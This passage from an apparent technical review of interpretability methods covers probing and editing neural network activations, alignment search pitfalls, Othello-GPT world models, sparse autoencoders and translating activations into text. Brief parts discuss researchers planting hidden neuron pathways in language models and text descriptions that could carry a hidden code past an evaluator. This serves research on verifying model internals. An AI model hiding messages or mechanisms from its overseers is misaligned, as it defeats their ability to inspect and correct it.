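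INLP and RLACE erase the concept, while the other four methods change its value. AlterRep trains the same series of linear probes as INLP but moves the activation to the opposite side of each probe's boundary. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack come from research on fooling image classifiers. They search for a small shift in the activation that flips a non-linear probe's prediction.

Each method's strength can be adjusted, and stronger edits were generally more complete but less selective. The table shows results for the final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

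| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | changes the value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | changes the value, non-linear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | changes the value, non-linear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | changes the value, non-linear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | erases | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | erases | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

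AlterRep and INLP use the same probes, so the gap between them most likely comes from the kind of edit. Because no real sentence has a subject without number, the validation probes' outputs for an erased activation may be uninformative. The scores also depend on the choice of equal probabilities for singular and plural as the goal of erasure. About 70% of the subjects in the test set were singular, and a probe that gave these frequencies as its probabilities after a perfect erasure would yield a completeness of only 0.60. Canby and colleagues defend the goal by arguing that a frozen network cannot relearn the frequencies. Still, the low scores may partly reflect how hard it is to verify an erasure.

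No method was reliable in all 12 layers. The three non-linear methods scored highest in layers 1 to 9, AlterRep scored highest in layers 10 to 12, and the two erasers scored lowest in almost every layer. A researcher who applied AlterRep in every layer might conclude that BERT does not use the subject's number in its early layers, only because the edit worked badly there.

More reliable edits also tended to change BERT's behaviour more. Without an edit, BERT chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time. At most settings, AlterRep made it choose the wrong form almost every time, as changing the subject's number should. But methods that change a value can't be compared fairly with methods that erase it, because a perfect erasure would leave BERT guessing and lower accuracy by about 49 points, while a perfect reversal would lower it by nearly 99. The trend within each method is more informative,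 though it has exceptions. The non-linear methods lowered accuracy most at settings beyond their most reliable ones, where they were almost perfectly complete but much less selective. An edit can therefore have a large effect on the task partly because it alters other information. This part of the experiment covered only the final layer, which feeds directly into the choice of word.

### Edits found by optimising the output

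In May 2026, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, applied the same scores to two models that generate text, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. They also introduced a method, HDMI, that needs no probe to find the edit. Let z_are(h) and z_is(h) be the scores that the model gives the two verbs before converting them into probabilities. HDMI moves the activation h in whatever direction most quickly increases

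M(h) = z_are(h) − z_is(h).

In the final layer, each score is the dot product of h with a stored output vector w, plus a constant. The direction is then w_are − w_is. The table gives the results for subject-verb agreement on the Wikipedia sentences.

| Model | Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| | AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
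| | FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-70M | HDMI | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| | AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| | FGSM | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

HDMI also did well on most of the other grammar tests, which came from the CausalGym benchmark, though FGSM clearly beat it on one of them in Llama (0.96 against 0.63). The benchmark's selectivity scores are less informative. The concept to preserve was the type of the most recent preposition, and in four of the tests every method scored exactly 1 on both models. The preposition type probably hardly varied in those tests, so no edit could have changed it.

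The method risks circular reasoning because it finds the edit by optimising the same output that would be measured to test whether the model uses the abstraction. Suppose the output vectors are (1, 0) for "is" and (0, 1) for "are", and the activation is (2, 0). The margin M is −2, so the model writes "is". Adding 1.5 times the direction (−1, 1) gives (0.5, 1.5), which raises M to 1, so the model writes "are". This switch follows from the arithmetic alone and would happen whatever the earlier layers had encoded. The same procedure could replace "Paris" with "London". The changed verb is therefore not evidence that the model uses the subject's number.

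Khorasani and colleagues avoid the most obvious form of this circularity by scoring the edited activation only with validation probes. But in the final layer, the activation already reflects which verb form comes next, and in a grammatical sentence the verb form matches the subject. A probe trained on the label "plural subject" could therefore succeed by detecting the model's preference for "are", which is what HDMI changes. High completeness might then mean only that the edit changed the preferred verb form and the probe detected that change. A more demanding test would derive the edit from "is" and "are" and check whether it also switches "has" to "have", or a later "it" to "they".

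### When the alignment map does the work

Distributed alignment search also uses the network's output to find its edit. It is less exposed to the problem because it has to find one rotation for all inputs, and the researcher can score that rotation on new pairs. The restriction to rotations matters a great deal. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, replaced the rotation with a general alignment map φ, which can be any reversible function. The edit becomes

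h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base) with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(h_source)).

With no limit on φ, any algorithm for a task can provably be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The proof mainly assumes that different inputs always produce different activations, and that at every layer some activation leads to each possible output.

In the addition example, suppose a network adds three digits as a + (b + c) and never computes a + b. Each activation is still unique to its input, so the invertible map φ can act as a lookup table that identifies the three digits, computes a + b and stores the result in one coordinate. After that coordinate is swapped, φ⁻¹ returns an activation that makes the network output the required total. Interchange accuracy for a + b is then perfect, even though the network never computes that sum.

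Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can also be learned in practice. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and short texts that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The hypothesised variable was whether the giver is the first or the second person named. With a flexible map, interchange accuracy was near perfect in untrained models of every size. The algorithm could also be aligned with the two smallest models, which never learned the task. In the largest model, an eight-layer map had nearly 100% interchange accuracy at every checkpoint, whereas a linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance.

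In the small network that compares two pairs of objects, rotations stopped working in the third hidden layer, which suggested that the network had already combined the two comparisons. This difference between layers also disappeared with a flexible, non-linear map, whose accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers.

High interchange accuracy therefore means little without a limit on the map's complexity. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to expect a linear encoding, though they concede that they cannot formally justify this preference. In other cases, they think the map's accuracy has to be weighed against its complexity, the same problem that arose with flexible probes. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. Running the same search on an untrained network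 takes little compute and shows how much the map can achieve alone.

One reply is that a lookup table should fail on new material, and the flexible map's accuracy was indeed low when the test texts contained names absent from training. Splitting the data by content as well as at random therefore catches at least some of these false alignments.

Another reply is that linear maps may be enough for the models people most want to study. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) states that there was no known case of a pretrained large language model encoding a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so. This supports the reply but doesn't settle the question, because most searches have used linear maps and would have missed such a case. Canby and colleagues also found that non-linear edits were the most reliable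 in BERT's first nine layers, which leaves open the possibility of non-linear encodings.

### Activations that the network never produces

Even a linear edit can create an activation unlike any that occurs on real inputs. Suppose the natural activations for one class fill a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). If we take the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that enough swaps of this kind will produce a point outside almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes. It also reports such departures from natural activations in practice for three common methods: adding a difference of means, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and a variant of distributed alignment search.

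Many of these shifts are harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input by W, a shift v with Wv = 0 has no effect on it. Others activate parts of the network that real inputs leave silent. In the paper's example, an activation has four numbers and the next layer has three neurons,

n₁ = σ(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5), n₂ = σ(h₂ − 0.5), n₃ = σ(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄),

where σ replaces negative numbers with zero. The network answers "A" if the three values add up to more than 0, and "B" otherwise. The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the last two rows show what happens when we add it to the activations of class B.

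| Input | Activation | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second case | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, first case | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, second case | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first case, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second case, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

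Both edits produce the expected answer, but the first does so only through n₃, which is 0 for every natural input. If we move that edited activation to the closest point between the two natural A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the total returns to 0 and the answer returns to "B".

An edit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extension of this example, the same edit gives "A" in one context but a third class in another, where a natural activation would not give that class.

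The route an edit takes matters to anyone who wants to know how the model normally chooses between "is" and "are", though it may not matter to someone who only wants to control the model.

### The subspace illusion

In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described a case in which a search for a concept's location could go wrong. As an illustration, suppose a network computes two numbers. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 for every real input, but if it were positive, later layers would produce "are". The network's verbs are normally determined through some other mechanism.

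Swapping either number alone doesn't change the output, because later layers ignore the first and the second never varies. But a swap along the diagonal direction (1, 1) does change it. The base activation is (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0), so the difference is (2, 0). The component of that difference along the diagonal is (1, 1), which makes the edited activation (0, 1). The second number is now positive, so the network writes "are". Distributed alignment search looks for a direction that produces the right answers when swapped, so it could select this diagonal as the location of the network's marker for plurality.

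Wu and colleagues published a reply in 2024. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026), the dispute is over how common such cases are in practice. To study cases where the answer is known, Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. A typical planted neuron computes σ(u·x − b), where x is the input to a feedforward step, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly larger than the highest value of u·x on the test prompts. The neuron is inactive on all of these prompts, so the model behaves as before, but an edit can activate it. Switching off the planted neurons then shows which edits depended on them.

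Distributed alignment search often used these planted pathways. When it was run on continuing sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she", the more visible kinds of pathway produced more than half of the effect in 81% to 100% of successful edits. For subject-verb agreement, that share of edits was at most 7% in GPT-2 Small but reached 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Interchange accuracy could therefore be high even when the mechanism was mostly artificial.

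### Detecting the wrong route

The obvious check, measuring how far an edited activation lies from natural ones, worked badly in Liu and Chen's tests. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46 (0.5 is chance) for identifying the successful edits that depended on planted pathways. Those edits tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine successes did, probably because a small change can flip the decision through a planted pathway, while the real mechanism often needs a larger one.

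Their own test looks at the layers after the edit:

1. For each later neuron, record its normal range in unedited runs that end in the same answer.
2. Apply the edit and note D, the margin by which the model prefers its answer.
3. Repeat the edited run, but force every later neuron to stay within its normal range. Call the new margin for the same answer D_c.
4. Divide the loss by the typical margin in unedited runs, D_typ.

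hidden-pathway contribution = max(0, D − D_c) / D_typ.

If the margin falls from 4 to 1 and the typical margin is 3, the contribution is 1. For pathways that push individual neurons outside their normal ranges, the AUROC was between 0.82 and 1.00, but these cases suit the test by design. Liu and Chen also tried a harder version, in which they spread the pathway over 128 neurons so that each stayed within its normal range but the combination was unusual. The AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of activity with natural ones raised the AUROC in most cases, but no version of the test worked on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

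The same test gives some support to Wu and colleagues' side of the dispute. In the four models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful edits by standard methods had a contribution above 1. The exception came when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal. In Qwen2.5-7B, they excluded only the main direction of variation and the direction that the ordinary search had found, and 49 of the 154 successful edits on subject-verb agreement then had a contribution above 1. These 49 are only candidate illusions, because no one knows the true mechanism there. The threshold detects at most 2.6% of the harder, combined pathways, so the low rates for standard methods do not rule those out.

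Researchers can also discourage unnatural edits during the search. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* describes a penalty on the distance between the edited activation and the average natural activation with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy. But an edited activation can be closer to natural ones and still activate a hidden pathway, as Liu and Chen confirmed by measuring distances. They instead penalised unusual activity in the later layers. On GPT-2 Small's pronoun task, this cut the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from over 98% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred the search from the genuine directions, nearly all of the remaining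 successes still came through the planted pathways, so a penalty does not make such restricted searches trustworthy.

### Controls for an editing experiment

A different pair of researchers, Yang Liu and Yuming Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, provide a good example of controls in use. Their network predicts the motion of two objects that can collide, and its hidden state has 192 numbers. They edited the state once, along four directions, to change an object's velocity, and then let the network predict 12 further steps without new observations. A simulator supplied the correct result. For an edit that should turn the subject of "the key to the cabinet" into a plural, the corresponding controls are:

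1. **No edit.** Run the sentence through the same code with the strength set to 0. The model should still write "is". If the test counts this run as a success, the test is too easy.
2. **A random direction of equal size.** This measures the effect of disturbing the activation in general. As with erasure, an equally large edit to another real concept is a stricter control.
3. **The wrong target.** Change the number of "cabinet" instead, or apply the edit at an unrelated word. The verb should stay singular.
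4. **Later steps.** Let the model continue the text. A plural subject should lead to "they" further on, and details that don't depend on number should stay the same.

An edit can have effects that appear only in later steps, not in the next word. In one of Khorasani and colleagues' examples, an edit changed "his" to "her" in a sentence about a boy, and the next sentence began with "She". The edit had evidently affected more than one pronoun, but the text now contradicted itself. In the collision network, Yang Liu and Yuming Chen estimated that only 2% to 3% of the edit's influence remained within the four edited directions after one step, so measuring only those directions would have missed most of it.

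The velocity edit passed these controls. In two of three newly trained networks, it met the required standard both with and without collisions. In the third, it met the standard in only one of those conditions. Random edits of equal size failed in all three networks. Edits to an object's position passed the basic test of predicting the new path in all three development networks, at each of three sizes, but so did random edits and no edit at all. Edits to the wrong object were also indistinguishable from the intended ones. The requested changes in position may have been so small that the original prediction was already close enough to pass.

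## When the network divides the world differently from people

Every test described so far starts from an abstraction a person chose. If that choice is slightly wrong, a sound test can fail on a network that encodes and uses a closely related abstraction. The best-documented example comes from the board game Othello.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

Othello players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour, and all the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore shows where discs are, but finding their current colours takes some computation.

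In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its 60 tokens stood for the squares that are empty at the start of a game, and the model was not given the board's layout. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, down from 93.29% before. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any of the games that began on one particular square, about a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02%.

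Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square of the board to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20.4%, hardly better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer reached an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. They concluded that the network encoded the board non-linearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network but relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table gives the accuracy in the best layer.

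| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The earlier example of a non-linear encoding explains this pattern. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. A disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. If the network has one direction for m and another for t, no linear probe can calculate their product, but a non-linear probe can.

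In hindsight, encoding discs as "mine" and "yours" makes sense because the rules are the same for both players, so the network can use the same weights to find legal moves for either side. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, since black and white look like the obvious categories only to someone who sees the discs.

### Changing the board inside the network

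Both groups tested whether the network uses the encoded board. Li and colleagues changed the state of one square by adjusting the activation h until the non-linear probe reported the new board:

h ← h − α ∂L/∂h,

where L is the probe's loss for the intended board and α is the step size. They repeated the edit in each layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers otherwise brought back information from the original board.

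If the changed board had N legal moves, the researchers compared these with the network's N most probable moves. They counted the illegal moves on the network's list and the legal moves missing from it, so each wrong move added two errors. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on 1,000 boards that can occur in a game, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach. The second result is especially strong evidence because the network could not have memorised what to do on boards that never occur in training.

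Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction at every layer. Flipping a disc this way reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing one with the "empty" direction reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. They also found a direction for discs that the last move had flipped, and subtracting it reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49. The network apparently uses "just flipped" as a concept, which few people would have thought to look for.

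The encoded board does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes got all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it got the whole board right. Edits to the encoded board still worked late in the game, averaging 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network combines several ways of finding legal moves, some of which don't need the whole board.

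### How much of the board the network computes

Later work has asked how much of the probes' success requires the network to compute anything. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares a probe's accuracy A with a floor F, the accuracy that simple features of the input allow, and a ceiling C, the best accuracy that the full input allows:

recovered share = (A − F) / (C − F).

For Othello, the floor is the accuracy of a classifier that is given who placed each disc and when, but ignores flips. The ceiling is 1, because the moves determine the board. For black and white, the floor was 0.80 and the linear probe reached 0.74, a recovered share of −30%. For "mine" and "yours", the floor was 0.81 and the linear probe reached 0.99, a recovered share of 92%. Without the floor, the 74% accuracy for black and white might have been taken as weak evidence that the network tracks colours.

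Garg's floor for black and white came from a non-linear classifier, which is a demanding comparison for a linear probe. With a linear classifier, the floor is 0.76, still slightly above the linear probe's score. Garg's non-linear probe for black and white recovered only 45% of the gap, but he trained it on far fewer positions than Li and colleagues used.

The network also computes the board differently from a person. A person can replay the game one move at a time, but an eight-layer transformer cannot do this for a game of up to 60 moves, because each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found evidence that the network uses many local rules instead. For example, if a player has moved to A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule gives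 the wrong result if B4 or C4 was already "mine", and later layers correct the mistake.

Lin and colleagues also examined the 1,036 arrangements of discs that make some move legal. Individual neurons in three of the later layers detected 75% of these arrangements almost perfectly. Switching off such a neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only about 1.5 percentage points on average, so the network does not depend heavily on any single neuron of this kind. They could not rule out that the network also contains a more compact algorithm. The findings fit Freeborn's view that networks often rely on locally reliable fragments, even though here the fragments produce a board that people would recognise.

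The training games matter too. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work by Vafa and colleagues on a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. When two openings led to the same board, that version could predict a move after one and reject it after the other. A probe that reads the same board after both openings would not reveal this difference.

### Testing how a network extrapolates

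Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, developed a test for such cases that requires neither a probe nor an edit. It examines how a network generalises when it learns something new:

1. Choose an abstraction that assigns a state to every input, such as the board that results from a list of moves.
2. Invent a new task in which the answer depends only on the state, for example by randomly assigning "yes" or "no" to each board.
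3. Train the network further on a small number of examples of this task.
4. Examine its answers on other inputs, and repeat with many invented tasks.

A network that generalises according to the board position should give the same answer to two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and should not consistently give the same answers to lists that lead to different boards. Vafa and colleagues call this test an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a tendency to generalise in one way when the examples permit several.

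Their best-known experiment used the motion of planets. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it learned to predict the planets' positions accurately. In Newtonian mechanics, the force between two bodies follows from their masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r between them:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. When Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to predict forces, it did poorly. They then searched for the formula that best described its predictions, and found a different formula for each sample of solar systems. None of them was Newton's law. The network behaved as if it had learned separate rules of thumb for separate cases.

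In Othello, networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the board, it often produced a wrong board with the right set of legal moves. Grouping boards this way makes sense for a network whose only previous task was to predict legal moves, but a person would consider the boards different.

This is consistent with the linear probes' 99.6% accuracy. A probe learns from many labelled examples of one chosen concept, so it can find a direction that the network does not favour when learning a new task. The new test measures which distinctions the network does favour. For example, we could train a language model to answer "yes" for plural subjects, using only sentences in which the noun nearest the verb has the same number as the subject. If the model then answered "no" for "the keys to the cabinet", it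 would be generalising by the nearest noun, even if a probe could read the subject's number perfectly.

The test requires further training, which changes the network's weights, so poor results may partly reflect the training method. A network may also fail because the tester chose the wrong abstraction. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Ziming Liu, Sanborn and colleagues changed how a transformer learned about orbits. With smoother outputs and noisy training data, it learned to fit an ellipse to each orbit, which is Kepler's description of planetary motion. It represented forces only when the researchers also restricted it to the most recent positions. The ellipse-fitting network would fail a test for Newtonian forces, although it had learned another abstraction that astronomers know well.

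### Matching features found without labels

Researchers can avoid choosing the concept in advance by first looking for recurring patterns in the activations and naming them afterwards. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which describes each activation h with a long list f of features, most of them zero:

f = σ(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂f + b₂.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fⱼ.

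The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction ĥ. The second penalises active features, so a larger λ leaves fewer of them active. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction.

The features have numbers instead of names. To name one, a researcher usually looks at the inputs that activate it most strongly, or has a language model describe them, and then checks whether the description predicts the feature's activity on new inputs. Looking only at the strongest examples can be misleading. A feature that is most active on "dogs" and "keys" may seem to mark plurals, but it may also respond more weakly to many singular nouns.

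If labels are available, one can treat the feature as a classifier. Its precision is the share of its active cases that contain the concept, and its recall is the share of the concept's cases in which it is active. These are usually combined as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a feature is active in 60 of 100 sentences with plural subjects and in 15 of 100 with singular ones. Its precision is 60/75, or 0.80, its recall is 0.60, and its F1 is 0.69. Because an autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any label by chance in a small sample. The researcher should therefore choose the best feature on one set of examples and report its score on another.

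Othello-GPT is a useful test of sparse autoencoders because linear probes had already shown which board features it encodes. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Only 9/180 Board State Features in OthelloGPT* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) reported an early attempt to recover those features. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) compared autoencoders by their highest F1 score for each board feature. Better training methods raised the scores, but the autoencoders still recovered less of the board than linear probes did. The network may therefore encode a concept even if an autoencoder has no feature for it.

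### When a general feature misses specific cases

One reason for such gaps is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They found features that seemed to mark all words beginning with a certain letter but were inactive for some of them. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might be inactive for "short" because a more specific feature for "short" encodes the first letter instead.

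The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the network represents "animal" with the direction (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) for dogs, so a dog gives the activation (1, 1). The autoencoder can reconstruct a dog exactly in two ways:

| Active features | Directions | Strengths | Penalty (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "animal" and "dog" | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| one feature for dogs | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 1.41 |

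The second solution has the lower penalty, so training favours it. The feature labelled "animal" is then active for cats and birds but inactive for dogs. A researcher who relied on this feature would conclude that the network does not represent dogs as animals, even though the activation for a dog contains the whole "animal" direction. A linear probe with weights (1, 0) would find that direction. Hierarchical abstractions are especially prone to this problem because every instance of the specific concept is also an instance of the general one.

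Comparisons from 2025 also favoured plain probes when the concept was known in advance. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on autoencoder features with ordinary probes on 113 data sets. The tests included difficult conditions in which a short list of meaningful features might have helped, such as few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and a change of context. The autoencoder probes did better on some data sets, but adding them to the standard methods available to choose from did not consistently improve the results. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), by a team at Google DeepMind, found that ordinary linear probes were also better at detecting harmful requests, particularly on unfamiliar kinds of data.

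These comparisons use known, labeled concepts, whereas the main attraction of autoencoders is that they can find unexpected ones. Cao and colleagues looked for illegal moves in Othello games without using labels, by measuring how far Othello-GPT's activation shifts from one move to the next. The AUROC was about 0.68 with the original activations and 0.75 with features from the best of eight autoencoder designs. The improvement is modest, and some of it may come from selecting the best of eight. With labels, linear probes could accurately separate legal moves from illegal ones.

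### Translating activations into text

Features still have to be labelled one at a time, and they come from a fixed list. Newer methods produce text directly from an activation. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes two. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a written description and tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The Jacobian lens finds patterns of activity that make particular words more probable later in the model's output. It can use any word in the model's vocabulary, but it produces single words rather than full descriptions. The survey by Barez and colleagues covers a third method, in which researchers train a language model to answer questions about activations.

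Comparing the reconstruction with the original activation tests the description. A common score is r², calculated as for the AlphaZero probes but over all the numbers in the activation. It is 1 if the reconstruction is exact, and 0 if the reconstruction is no more accurate than always guessing the average activation.

Even a high score does not guarantee that every statement in the description is true, and a false one may concern the very abstraction the researcher cares about. Suppose half of all subjects are plural, and whether the subject is singular or plural accounts for 1% of the variation in a layer. A description that always gets this wrong produces an error twice as large as using the average would. The squared error is then four times as large, or 4% of the variation, so r² could still be 0.96 if the description gets everything else right.

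If the two halves of the system are trained together, the text might also work as a code, with the choice or order of words carrying information that the sentences do not express. Paraphrasing the description would test for this, because the reconstruction should remain about as good if it depends only on the meaning. Another check is to change "plural" to "singular" in the description, reconstruct the activation and insert it into the model. If the description is accurate and the model uses the subject's number there, its output should change from "are" to "is". Researchers can also test the method on models they have trained to have a known hidden property. Without such checks, a translation is best treated as a source of hypotheses to test with probes and edits.

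### The case for studying non-human concepts

All these methods end in human language. Pierucci and colleagues argue that this may hide part of what networks represent. They divide the distinctions that a model represents and uses, M, into those that people can adequately relate to their own concepts, H, and the rest:

X = M \ H.

They call the members of X xeno-representations. One of their hypothetical examples is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, an unexpected chord at the end of a musical phrase, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a program's result. A person might call this "violated expectation", but the model might be using a more exact distinction that people have no word for.

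Their argument rests partly on how researchers search. Probes need labels, Network Dissection needs a list of concepts, and even researchers who find features without labels usually judge them by whether a person can name them. Unsurprisingly, the published results are mostly familiar concepts. In safety tests, a model might act on a distinction that matters but does not fit categories such as deception or self-preservation.

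Pierucci and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. There are only countably many finite descriptions, meaning they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If an activation can take infinitely many values, there are too many sets of possible activations to number this way, so most of them have no finite description. But nearly all these sets are arbitrary, as the paper acknowledges, and nothing suggests that a network uses them. A trained network's weights are also a finite description of everything it computes. The argument doesn't show whether that description can be made short enough for a person to understand, which is what matters in practice.

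The paper proposes a research programme to look for structures that can be located repeatedly across a defined set of inputs and have reproducible effects when edited, but whose descriptions remain poor or unstable. Researchers could then study what activates such a structure, what it resembles and what it changes before they know what it means. The paper does not report any confirmed xeno-representation.

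The third condition is the hardest to establish, as Othello-GPT illustrates. A researcher who used only linear probes for black and white would have found a structure that affected the network's moves but fitted those labels poorly. The labels that fit were "mine" and "yours", a distinction every player knows. A poor fit may therefore mean only that nobody has tried the right description.

People can also learn new concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero that seemed to go beyond those in human games. They showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated the concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions. This supports Pierucci and colleagues' claim that tests based on existing human concepts miss something. It also shows that teaching can move a concept from X to H, at least in part,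 since a player can find the right moves without being able to state the concept.

### Evidence that networks converge on similar categories

X might be small if networks usually learned categories like those of people, and there is some evidence that they do. Individual neurons in AlexNet matched human concepts far more often than random directions did, and the directions for grammatical number and for "mine" and "yours" correspond to simple human ideas. Nobody explicitly trained these networks to represent grammatical number or the owner of a disc. Both distinctions are useful for the networks' tasks, which may be why people have them too.

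Experiments with Othello show that a network can learn almost the same internal arrangement of the board from different inputs. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on pairs of games. In one pair, both games had the same rules, but the second scrambled the tokens for the squares. The probe directions for the two games initially looked unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.03. After a single rotation of each layer's directions, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way.

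In other pairs of games, the rules differed, but probes trained on one game could edit the board in the other nearly as well as that game's own probes, even for the pair whose directions were only moderately similar. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and found that a linear map could align their activations closely. But all seven learned from the same games, so the agreement may come from the data and the task.

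Pierucci and colleagues describe a dispute over how far the representations of larger models converge. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, models approach a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data. Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected the similarity measures for model size and found much weaker evidence that the overall arrangement of items converges. The same items were still close neighbours across models. For instance, the models might all place dogs near cats but differ in how far they place animals from vehicles.

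Two networks could learn the same distinction from the same data even if no person would recognise it, so agreement between networks doesn't establish agreement with people. Language models also learn from human writing, so human categories are among the regularities they are trained to predict. The convergence results make it plausible that many useful abstractions will be familiar, but they can't show how much of a network's activity falls outside the familiar ones. To estimate this directly, researchers could select structures by their effect on the network's output, whether or not anyone can name them, and then count how many they can describe well enough to predict their behaviour on new inputs.
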